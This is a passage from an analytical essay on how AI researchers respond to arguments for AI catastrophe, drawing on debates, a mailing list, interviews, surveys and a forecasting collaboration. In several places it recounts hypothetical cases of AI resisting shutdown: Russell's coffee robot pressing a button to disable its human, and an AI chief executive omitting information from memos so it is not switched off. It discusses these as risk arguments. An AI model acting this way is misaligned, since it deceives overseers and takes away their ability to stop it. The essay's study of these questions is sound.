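Etzioni had also complained that gloomy predictions often ignore AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Mark Zuckerberg similarly said, during a public quarrel with Musk, that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars. Russell discusses both remarks in his 2019 article and asks whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity". The remarks fail as replies to the core arguments, but they make more sense as replies to someone who says that AI is bad and researchers should stop, which is what a researcher may hear when a celebrity warns of extinction.

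Russell has this reaction in mind when he blames tribalism. He finds it odd that the AI100 report defended AI by doubting that the field could reach its own goal, and compares this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. The oddness of the argument supports his explanation, since people who had thought calmly about how to defend AI would be unlikely to choose it.

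However, the report was long and had plenty of room for reasons. He also says he met the worst arguments at conferences as well as in articles. One was that machines have never killed millions of people, so by induction they never will. Conference audiences are mostly researchers, who don't need AI defended to them.

Defending a field is also easy to confuse with herding, because in both cases a researcher sides with her colleagues. The difference should show in what she tells them when no outsiders are present. If she was defending the field, she can admit to them that one of the arguments bothers her, whereas if she was protecting her standing, she still has to be careful around them and might be frank only in a confidential interview.

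### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, the Canadian series Munk Debates held a debate on the resolution that AI research and development "poses an existential threat". Bengio, who had changed his mind by then, argued for it with the physicist Max Tegmark. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Each speaker had six minutes for an opening statement, and the audience voted before and after the debate.

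LeCun and Mitchell disagreed about a good deal. In *Munk debate on AI*, a viewer says Mitchell's central view was that superhuman AI is too far off to take seriously now, and quotes her warning against "unfounded speculations of emerging superintelligent AI". LeCun expected such systems to arrive eventually, but thought nobody would be stupid enough to build a dangerous one without knowing how to control it. So Mitchell rejected the assumption that the core arguments start from, while LeCun rejected the steps about bad goals and control. Because the debate put them on the same team, neither had any reason to question the other. The viewer would have preferred a second speaker who shared LeCun's view that AI can easily be made safe and could argue for it.

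About two-thirds of the audience supported the resolution at the start. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a 3-point swing against it and declares LeCun and Mitchell the winners. Others who wrote about the debate put the swing at 4 or 6 points. In the comments on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, someone who attended recalls that the page for the final vote wouldn't load, so the people who did vote may not have been typical.

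Even a reliable swing of 3 points would be weak evidence of who argued better. One commenter there explains why an audience might move against the majority in any debate. If 67% support a resolution and a tenth of each side changes its mind, supporters lose 6.7 points and gain 3.3, for a net loss of 3.4. That is about what happened, and it could happen even if the two teams were equally persuasive. Munk Debates (2023) was probably wrong to announce that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In this example, 10% changed their minds.

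The debate is better evidence of how the format affects arguments. One commenter, a self-described "AI doom skeptic", thought that it "mostly ended up with shallow, 101 level arguments (on all sides)". Another commenter said that settling the matter would take research on the capabilities and limits of AI, which nobody presented, mainly because it would have been too technical for the public. If worried experts also argue badly on a stage, herding among the unworried can't be the whole explanation for shallow arguments. But some of the replies weren't shallow in the sense used here. Mitchell argued that an intelligent AI could figure out what people wanted, which is a reason to doubt the bad-goals step. The usual answer is that a system could understand what people want and still pursue something else.

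### The Montreal mailing list

If the adversarial setting of public debate explains the shallow rebuttals, researchers should give better replies when they talk to one another. Krueger described some of those replies in a recollection he published in 2026. He joined the University of Montreal as a master's student in deep learning in 2013, when it was one of the best places in the world for the subject. He expected that the experts would have good reasons not to worry about extinction, would be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or wouldn't have really thought about the risk. A few were looking forward to being replaced, but mostly they hadn't thought about the risk.

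Over drinks, a labmate asked the group what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger said he thought it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. They seemed surprised that he had a view at all.

Then *Superintelligence* came out. Krueger remembers nearly all AI researchers being annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation, and thinks they engaged with the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. If so, there were replies to judge only because of the public debate, and they came mostly from people already on the defensive.

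Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, had gone on Radio Canada to play down the concerns. He posted the interview to the group's mailing list along with an article about the open letter. This was apparently the Popular Science article, since Krueger's reply quotes a correction printed at the end of it. Krueger wrote that he agreed more with "the alarmists" and pointed to the passage about systems that avoid deactivation. The thread ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

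People in the laboratory also argued about it face to face. Krueger's most vivid memory is of Bengio arguing that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent. This is a fair point against the view that bigger brains are always cleverer, and perhaps a reason to doubt that researchers could reach superhuman AI just by enlarging their networks. But it is a shallow rebuttal, because it gives no reason to think that superhuman systems would lack goals, have good ones or lose to people. Bengio had no word limit, and he was talking to people who worked on neural networks every day.

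Krueger also recalls Bengio saying that the concerns in the press arose because "people read too much science fiction". In 2016, Bengio told Knight that people were connecting impressive demonstrations with the science fiction they had seen. He seems to have given journalists the same reasons he gave his students, which suggests that the public setting wasn't the main cause of his replies.

The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from one participant's memory about ten years later, and he was arguing for the other side. The argument he remembers best may be the worst one he heard. He reproduces his own first email but not Bengio's 11 replies, which may have been much better than the remark about whales. A student who wrote to the mailing list also knew that a famous supervisor and all of his labmates would read the message. Finally, the thread began with a radio interview and a magazine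 article, so even inside the laboratory people were partly arguing about the press.

Krueger's account fits several other explanations. Researchers who hadn't thought about the question may have been busy or may have disapproved of speculation. He says that nearly everyone he talked to about it over the following years mocked him or called him crazy, which would give a worried colleague good reason to keep quiet. However, the 66-email thread suggests that the subject wasn't forbidden, and a professor who replied 11 times probably wasn't too busy to think about it.

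### A better argument on Facebook

LeCun once argued much better in a public debate than in the op-ed that started it. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written "Don't Fear the Terminator" for Scientific American, which claimed that intelligence doesn't produce a drive for domination "any more than horns do". When LeCun posted the op-ed on Facebook, a reader named Elliot Olds replied with the argument from instrumental convergence and said he had never seen LeCun address it directly. Russell and Bengio joined in, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

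Russell described a simple mathematical model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human may switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is *p*, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. It therefore presses the button whenever *p* is above zero, even though it has no hatred or survival instinct.

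Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. In the model, if pressing the button carries a chance *r* that people destroy the robot before it gets the coffee, pressing is worth 1 − *r*, and the robot should press only if *r* is smaller than *p*. This is a real objection to the control step, though *r* presumably falls as machines become more capable. LeCun gave five answers, including that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave safeguards out of the objective, that they could add new terms when problems arose, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would beat it. Russell replied that Facebook had itself given a very powerful system the wrong objective when it maximised clicks.

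Bengio summed up the disagreement as one over whether people can give machines the right values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not.

The thread was public and hardly friendly. LeCun complained in it that Russell had called him stupid in Vanity Fair, but he still gave reasons against particular steps in the argument, which suggests that privacy isn't essential for this. He had more room than in the op-ed, and someone who knew the argument had asked him specifically about the step he was avoiding. He had also been arguing about AI risk for years, and not everyone would have had five answers ready.

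### What a public dismissal is worth

If the setting explains a researcher's shallow reply, outsiders shouldn't think much less of her judgement. They also shouldn't assume she has better reasons that nobody has heard, especially since Karnofsky looked for such reasons and didn't find them. LeCun's objections on Facebook should be judged on their merits. A researcher who has never given a reason in any setting has offered only a conclusion, and she may have sounded more certain than she was because she was defending her field.

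The question she was answering also matters. Bengio's replies to Knight were good evidence in 2016 that nobody was about to build superintelligence in a garage, and the answers from Etzioni's 80 fellows were decent evidence that most experts thought it was more than 25 years away. This should have reassured anyone whose worry depended on imminent danger, but people who were worried because of the core arguments had learned almost nothing about whether those arguments were sound.

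## Whether researchers argue differently in private

If reputational herding or pluralistic ignorance was common, researchers should sound more worried in private than in public. If the setting of public debate made their rebuttals shallow, they should argue better in private, though they may not sound more worried. If they were short of time or found the conclusion wildly improbable, their rebuttals should be as brief in private as in public.

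The best test would compare what the same people say in public and in private. Nobody appears to have done this for a large group, even in 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence is a few individual cases, such as Bengio's remarks to his students and to reporters. But many researchers have answered questions about AI catastrophe in interviews, surveys and emails, where they had no debate to win. The four collections of answers discussed here all date from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so they cover roughly the period when Ng and Etzioni gave their replies.

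### Answering one step at a time

In early 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, emailed AI researchers and offered to pay them for an interview about the future of the field. The invitation didn't mention AI safety. *Interviews*, the project's website, reports 97 interviews, 92 of them with people chosen at random from those who had submitted to two large machine learning conferences. The median age was about 30, and PhD students were the largest group. Each researcher talked with Gates on Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes, and most had no reason to expect that anyone outside the project would read the transcript.

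Gates presented parts of the core arguments to researchers and asked for a reaction to each. One part covered much of the bad-goals step, using the example of an owner who tells an AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Nobody knows how to turn such wishes into a formula that captures all of them, so the machine may pursue something slightly different. Gates asked what researchers thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

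Next, the chief executive notices that its plans fail when people shut it off, so it leaves information out of the memos it writes for the humans who approve its work. Gates asked whether highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off, and whether this is dangerous. Such an incentive would be an example of instrumental convergence.

| Claim | Researchers who answered | Accepted it at some point | Rejected it at some point | Accepted it and never rejected it |
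|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems will miss their designers' intentions | 95 | 55 (58%) | 58 (61%) | At most 37 (39%) |
| Systems will avoid being shut off | 91 | 55 (60%) | 51 (56%) | At most 40 (44%) |

The last column is calculated from the others. If 55 of 95 people accepted the claim about designers' intentions and 58 rejected it, at least 18 must have done both in the same conversation. Some probably changed their minds as they talked, and others may have accepted one part and rejected another. The higher figures are therefore generous estimates of support for the arguments, but even the lower ones are far from showing unanimous dismissal.

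Most of the objections were relevant. Researchers told Gates that engineers would solve the problem during normal development, that they would test systems before releasing them, and that perfect alignment isn't necessary. These are all reasons to doubt the bad-goals step. The most common objections to the shutdown claim were that nobody would design the system's objective that way and that humans or other AI systems would keep watch. LeCun gave Russell similar answers on Facebook. A vaguer objection was that humans have alignment problems too. This might mean that a misaligned machine would be no worse than a misaligned person, but a person usually has much less power.

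Some objections were more original. One interviewee described GPT-3 as a crowd of personalities picked up from the internet, and asked how well any one of them could make and carry out a plan while sharing the machine with the rest. This is a good reason to doubt that training had produced a goal-directed system. A reader of the transcripts Gates posted replied that a company building an AI chief executive would try to make it coherent, because incoherence also makes a system less useful.

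These are better arguments than the average op-ed contains, as the public-debate explanation predicts. But Gates presented the steps one by one and asked about each, so people would have found it hard to reply without addressing one. The limited-time explanation predicts the same improvement, because researchers who had never worked through the arguments would engage with them once they were paid to spend an hour on them.

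Other details suggest that the researchers had limited time to think about the dangers, rather than that they were hiding their worries. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only about 40% had heard of AI alignment, the usual name for the problem of giving machines the right goals. Of the 55 who accepted the claim about designers' intentions, 30 hadn't heard of alignment. Some of them may have known the worry under another name, but most probably weren't hiding a considered opinion about it. Gates also found that most researchers hadn't thought about what the world would be like in fifty years. Many assumed that companies, governments or society would take care of the dangers, much like the bystanders who heard a seizure and left it to the other listeners.

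The interviews are weaker evidence about low prior plausibility. Gates asked whether certain behaviour was likely and dangerous, and a researcher could say yes while giving human extinction one chance in a thousand. Eleven people volunteered that AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks, which is what someone with a low prior might say. (Russia invaded Ukraine during the interviews, and some of them mentioned it.)

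The interviews don't fit well with a strict norm against speculation. Nearly everyone gave some answer when Gates asked whether and when people would build AI capable of doing all current human jobs, and 73 of the 97 said at some point in the interview that it would happen. Some objected that it's hard to foresee how future systems will fail until those systems are closer. But the researchers had agreed to a paid conversation about the future, so they could hardly refuse to discuss it. The norm might still explain what they say when nobody has invited them to speculate.

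Agreeing with an argument in conversation also takes little commitment. Gates was worried about AI catastrophe and often argued back, and people tend to be polite to an interviewer who is paying them. Thirteen researchers said they might be interested in working on alignment. About five months later, Gates asked whether the interview had led them to do anything new at work, and none of the eleven who answered said it had. This suggests that many of the researchers who accepted the arguments did not believe them very strongly. It doesn't show that they had pretended to agree, since people can accept an argument and still go back to their own research.

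### What the question was

In 2016, AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers and asked some of them how much people's concerns about future risks from AI came from misunderstanding AI research, and what the most important misunderstandings were. Grace (2017) reports in *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?* that 118 researchers answered the first question, which was multiple-choice, and most of them thought the concerns were largely due to misunderstandings. The second question was open-ended, and 74 people answered it.

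Grace grouped these answers and thought the first three groups expressed a single view. On this view, the public sees a few impressive examples of AI, but these are a large fraction of what it can do, and it often fails on slight variations. It needs very well-specified problems and nobody knows how to make it general, so human-level AI is extremely far away. Smaller groups were about unemployment, surprising events, and AI ruling or fighting people.

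The researchers' main answer is Ng's point about Mars with more technical detail, so it disputes none of the three steps. They gave it in a survey rather than a public debate, and Grace published their answers as paraphrases and counts, so they risked little embarrassment. If they had been holding back better objections because of public pressure, the survey's blank box was a good place to write them.

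However, the question encouraged people to respond to the headlines. As Grace points out, "people's concerns" could mean Russell's argument about systems that optimise the wrong variables or a reporter's fear of killer sex robots. Someone thinking only of the robots could reasonably reply that AI is nowhere near that good. Grace also suspected that researchers often assume nobody should worry about a danger decades in advance, and so wrongly suppose that anyone who is worried expects dangerous AI soon. Researchers would make this sort of mistake if they had never read the case for worrying, which again fits limited time but also fits a low prior.

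An older set of interviews covers researchers' views on extinction itself. According to *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, Alexander Kruel, who posted online as XiXiDu, published them between 2011 and 2013. He emailed experts a list of questions, including how likely "badly done" AI was to cause human extinction. He defined "badly done" broadly, as an AGI that could modify itself and that nobody had proved safe.

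AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 experts and concludes that most of them found extinction implausible. Among the answers it selects, Tim Finin put the probability at 0.1%, Brandon Rohrer at less than 1%, and Paul Cohen at "near zero". Pat Hayes wrote, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Kevin Korb rejected the bad-goals step, arguing that people have every prospect of building an AI that behaves reasonably towards humans. Michael Dyer, by contrast, was certain that humans would lose their dominance, and thought their survival would depend on whether their "robot masters" chose to keep some of them.

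Twenty respondents also estimated when AI would be about as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming that nothing interrupted progress. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2035, which was less than 25 years away. So these experts probably had a different main reason for dismissing extinction from Etzioni and many people in Grace's survey, who thought the danger was too distant. Most of them expected the machines fairly soon but didn't expect disaster, which suggests that they found it implausible to begin with or had some objection to the core arguments that they hadn't spelled out. The sample was unusual, though, because 10 of the 27 participants AI Impacts classified were AGI researchers, who were a small minority in the field as a whole.

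Kruel conducted his interviews by email, so respondents could write as much as they wanted. In one interview, which he posted as XiXiDu, the respondent described a specific route to disaster and multiplied six rough probabilities, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1, to get 0.000045, or about 1 in 22,000. The respondent added that the scenario was fairly narrow, so the total risk could be higher. The calculation shows that Kruel's format allowed careful answers, so lack of space would not explain a short answer from Hayes.

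But Kruel's interviews can't show whether researchers were hiding their worries, because the interviews weren't private. His standard email, which *Interview Series On Risks From AI* reproduces, asked for permission to publish the answers. Someone who feared for her reputation would have been as careful with him as with a newspaper. A busy professor who received odd-sounding questions from a stranger might also have answered in one line just to be helpful. The interviews are slight evidence against the idea that hostile debate caused the shallow replies, and slight evidence for the idea that a low prior did, but they are almost no evidence about reputational herding.

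| Collection | Who would see the answers | What researchers had to answer | Typical response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel | Anyone, with names attached | How likely is extinction from badly done AI? | A very low probability |
| Grace | The public, as paraphrases and counts | What do worried people misunderstand? | AI is much further off than they think |
| Gates | Gates, and later the public with names removed | Is this particular claim right? | Agreement, or an objection to the claim |

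The quality of the answers seems to depend more on the question than on who would see the answers. Grace's respondents had nearly as much privacy as Gates's but mostly wrote about timing, while LeCun gave five relevant objections publicly on Facebook when asked about instrumental convergence. Bengio's remark about whales is a partial exception, because Krueger had already pointed the mailing list to a passage on systems that avoid deactivation. The cases are so few, and the people in them so different, that this pattern is only plausible.

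If it's right, part of the public-debate explanation still holds. Journalists rarely ask about a particular step of the argument, so researchers rarely address one. But the hostility of the debate and having an audience would matter less than that explanation suggests. The pattern also fits limited time well, since researchers who hadn't looked for the steps would need someone to show them. It fits reputational herding less well, because a researcher who was afraid to speak publicly should have been franker in Grace's survey, and few of the answers Grace describes sound as if they came from people who were secretly alarmed.

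### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

If pluralistic ignorance was common, researchers should also have underestimated how many of their colleagues would admit to worry in a survey. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues tested this among researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). They wanted to know where NLP researchers were wrong about one another's opinions. One of their examples was a young researcher who avoids a topic she thinks is important because she believes the community doesn't value it.

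The survey received 480 responses, and its analysis covers the 327 from people with at least two recent publications at the field's main venues, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Respondents agreed or disagreed with 32 statements, with no neutral option, and then chose one of five bands, such as 20–40%, to estimate the share of their colleagues who would agree.

One statement was that decisions by AI or machine learning systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Respondents predicted, on average, that 37% would agree, and 36% of those who took a side did. They predicted that 56% would agree that AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 58% did.

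Their predictions were much worse on other subjects. Only 17% agreed that larger versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but the average prediction was 47%. While 82% wanted more use of ideas from neighbouring sciences, the average prediction was 53%. On at least 18 of the 32 statements, the average prediction was off by ten percentage points or more. So the method could detect when researchers misjudged their colleagues' views, and it did on several subjects, but not on catastrophe.

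This is the best evidence against pluralistic ignorance in any of the four collections, though it's less decisive than it looks. People who are unsure what their colleagues think tend to guess towards the middle. Suppose respondents thought 24% of their colleagues would agree, but moved their answers halfway towards 50%. The average prediction would then be 37%, which looks accurate even though everyone's real impression was a third too low. An accurate average can also hide large individual errors if some guesses are far too low and others far too high. The result is perhaps twice as likely if researchers understood each other reasonably well as if pluralistic ignorance was widespread.

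Gates's interviews contain a small hint of the opposite. Of the 41 people who said how they would like to change their colleagues' beliefs about AI, 18 wanted them to care more about ethics or safety. If nearly half of a group wishes the others cared more, some of them may be underestimating how much the others care. But Gates had invited complaints about colleagues, "ethics or safety" includes privacy and bias as well as extinction, and another 13 people said AI was overhyped.

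The 36% figure also makes a field-wide cascade unlikely, because more than a third of respondents disagreed with the supposed consensus before anyone had shown them an argument. Smaller cascades are still possible, since researchers could have copied colleagues in their own laboratories, with different laboratories settling on different views. Gates's interviews don't provide the same evidence against a cascade, because an hour discussing the arguments with a well-informed person might be enough to end one.

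However, many of the 36% may not have had the core arguments in mind. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a post by a member of the team, says that people interpreted the statement in many ways, including that an AI system could fail in an unfamiliar situation and launch weapons, which would not require a goal-directed machine. One reader commented that "plausible" could mean a 1% chance to one person and a believable film plot to another. Other respondents told Michael and colleagues that they would have agreed if the statement had described something milder than all-out nuclear war. Agreement was higher among women, at 46%, and among people from under-represented minorities, at 53%. Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups may be thinking of the harm that technology already does to them.

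### Volunteers and op-ed writers

Researchers who agree to an interview differ from those who write op-eds. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the random sample replied to the invitation, and that those who did were friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to talk about their work, to help or to get the money. Friendly people are probably more willing than most to agree with an interviewer. And if limited time is the main reason for shallow rebuttals, that explanation best fits the busiest researchers, who never answered the email.

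With a response rate of 5%, the interviews alone are compatible with almost any level of agreement in the whole field. If 58% of the people who replied accept a claim, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3%, if everyone who didn't reply rejects it, to about 98%, if they all accept it. Neither extreme is believable, especially since the invitation didn't reveal what Gates wanted to discuss, but the field could easily have been twenty points more sceptical than the sample. The NLP survey had a similar response rate, and it over-represented Americans and probably Twitter users.

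Selection affects published opinion pieces too, and it can make researchers look as if they are hiding something when they aren't. Suppose that 36% of a field thinks an AI catastrophe is plausible and 64% doesn't, and that everyone who writes about the subject says what they believe. If the second group is three times as likely to write, only 16% of the published articles will call a catastrophe plausible. A confidential survey would then show more than twice as much concern as the articles do, and readers might conclude that researchers were afraid to speak. Krueger remembers researchers who took up the subject mainly because they felt attacked, which makes this kind of selection likely.

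A gap between public articles and private surveys is therefore poor evidence of reputational herding unless the same people say different things in each. That comparison isn't possible for most of Gates's sample, because 83 researchers agreed to share their transcripts only with their names removed. Two interviewees let Gates publish theirs under their own names: Littman, who had written the 2015 op-ed against "doomsday" fears, and the machine learning researcher David Duvenaud.

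## Whether studying the arguments changes minds

Studying the case for AI catastrophe should sway researchers who dismissed it because they lacked time to examine it much more than those who thought it very unlikely. Single cases can't establish which kind of researcher is more common. Bengio, for instance, read Russell's book on the subject without changing course, but there are several possible reasons for that.

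### What experts have heard of

If researchers never had time for the arguments, many of them should be unfamiliar with the main ideas. To check this, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, from graduate students to published authors, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and about 10% answered.

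Respondents rated how well they knew various terms, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) and a third for the alignment problem.

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results section 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or better. Another 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had at least come across the name.

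Even the corrected figure makes it hard to believe that most experts had studied the case and found a flaw in it. But people can know an idea without knowing what specialists call it. In the same survey, 43% were just as unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimisation", the textbook name for choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data. Most people in machine learning do roughly this as a regular part of their work. And 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, so some of them must have accepted the substance of instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

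Researchers' unfamiliarity with the arguments also doesn't show that limited time was the reason, since researchers who found the conclusion absurd or trusted their colleagues' verdict wouldn't have read about it either. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know whether people who do read the arguments change their minds.

Field used nine statements drawn from objections in Gates's interviews to compare the views of people who were familiar with AI safety concepts and people who weren't. Those who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement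 with its premises.

A correlation of −0.23 is weak. Its square is about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in people's answers. With about a hundred respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.04 to −0.41. The answers also may not have been firm opinions, because at least 19% of respondents must have agreed both that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about (42% agreed) and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% agreed).

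### Who reads about AI catastrophe

The larger problem is that familiarity with the ideas was not randomly assigned among these experts. People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it than people who think the worry is silly. Friends can also produce the correlation, since a student whose flatmates work on AI safety may pick up both the vocabulary and the concern from them rather than from reading. And, as Trammell pointed out, people who aren't convinced by the early arguments tend to leave, so those who know the later ones will mostly be believers.

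The way Field found the safety researchers makes this worse. Most of them had taken part in the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. People apply for such fellowships because they already think AI safety is important, and then learn the terms there.

There were only about eight safety researchers, judging by the percentages Field gives, but eight can matter a good deal in a survey this small. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was about 1.6, against roughly 3.3 for everyone else. Suppose they averaged 3.5 on Field's familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, and everyone else averaged 1.1. (Those two figures are guesses, though they fit the published percentages.) If safety researchers are 8% of the sample, and the standard deviations are 1.3 for familiarity and 1.2 for agreement, the gap between the two groups alone gives a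 correlation of

0.08 × 0.92 × 2.4 × (−1.7) ÷ (1.3 × 1.2) ≈ −0.19.

So most of the −0.23 could appear even if familiarity made no difference at all among safety researchers or among everyone else.

The result about switching off AI holds up a little better. About 25 respondents counted as familiar with scalable oversight, and 15% of them, or about four people, agreed. If eight of the 25 were safety researchers and none of those agreed, then four of the other 17 did, or 24%. That is still well below 41%, but a couple of people changing their answers would close much of the gap.

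Field did include one experiment, in which respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings about technology, by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article on AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the data weren't strong enough to show that the texts had an effect.

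Random assignment prevents bias from people choosing whether to read the arguments, but the reading took less than five minutes. Only 87 people got past that part of the survey, or about 22 per text if they were evenly divided, so Field could easily have missed a small effect. Someone who was still sceptical afterwards may have a low prior, or may have spent too little time on the arguments.

An hour of discussion can change minds more, at least with a friendly audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event where Soares summarised the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised questions and counterarguments, and the audience asked more questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average probability they gave for extinction or permanent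 disempowerment, assuming nobody impedes AI companies, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Limited time predicts this pattern, since the people who had heard least changed their views most. But the study had no comparison group, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The most important limitation is that the audience started at 50%, so it had no low prior to overcome. The self-described experts may already have heard the arguments, and the 20% who became less worried were two people.

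The event is more useful as a warning that the correlation between knowledge and concern depends a great deal on who is asked. Before the event, familiarity had no clear relation to how likely people thought a catastrophe was. Afterwards, the more familiar people gave lower estimates, with a correlation of −0.25. The correlation in Field's survey was about as strong, but there the more familiar people were more worried.

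### Two months of argument

The longest test so far grew out of a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. The institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median expert said 3%, the median superforecaster said 0.38%, and neither group persuaded the other much. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments before, and that a few months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them.

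So the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which involved 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

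The sceptics first read a long series of essays by Karnofsky, along with other material on the risk. Both groups then argued on a private forum and in about 35 moderated one-hour video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with specialists, including one from DeepMind. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

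At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

The odds implied by the sceptics' median estimate rose by a factor of about 1.2, but they would have had to rise by a factor of 333 to reach the concerned group's starting point. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, and the group's mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Only one of the six cited anything like an argument about the risk itself, having learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared.

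The two sides seem to have understood each other. In a survey afterwards, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists matched well. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against blaming the disagreement on too little engagement, and later in the same report "strong evidence". "Moderate" is closer, because the researchers judged the match themselves and some participants still complained of being misunderstood. Even so, Alexander's explanation looks much less likely for these 22 people than it did for the tournament.

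They weren't unusually stubborn, either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars from other fields said somebody's beliefs had shifted in their own collaborations, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

The result can't show how a typical machine learning researcher would respond to the same 80 hours. The institute picked sceptics who had given less than 1% in the tournament, which excluded anyone already persuaded by the months of earlier argument. Most of the 11 were skilled at general forecasting, which rewards starting from how often similar things have happened, and few were AI specialists. Their response was therefore appropriate for people selected for their low priors.

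### What was left to disagree about

Both groups thought powerful AI was likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outdo people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%, so the sceptics' reason for doubting a catastrophe was different from Etzioni's. But the sceptics expected the last few per cent, and the physical skills a machine would need to run things, to take far longer. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

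They also disagreed about three questions that correspond to Grace's steps: how often AI systems would develop goals that lead them to kill people, whether killing everyone would be hard even for a very capable machine, and how well society would respond. Sceptics argued, for example, that deception and violence have serious drawbacks for a machine, and that systems trained on human data would probably absorb human values. These are reasons against the core arguments, whether or not they're good ones.

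These disagreements reflected a difference in method. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted arguments with many untested steps. The concerned participants thought that past rates tell us little about something so new, and that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or a very low quality of life in that period, and the concerned group gave 40%.

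Rosenberg and colleagues warn that worried readers may be disappointed to find "few specific refutations" of the arguments, and sceptics repeating that the long-term future is hard to predict. That reply is shallow in the sense used here. But the people who gave it had spent the equivalent of two working weeks on the subject and had described the opposing case accurately. The report also hid their names, so they had no audience to impress. People can therefore give this reply after studying the arguments closely, so the same words in an op-ed don't show that the writer copied a colleague or never looked at the arguments.

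These sceptics also took the risk seriously. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them wrote, and another thought that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity as to a 25% chance. A low prior evidently doesn't have to lead to the indifference that many published replies convey, so that indifference needs some further cause, such as haste or never having multiplied the probability by the size of the loss.

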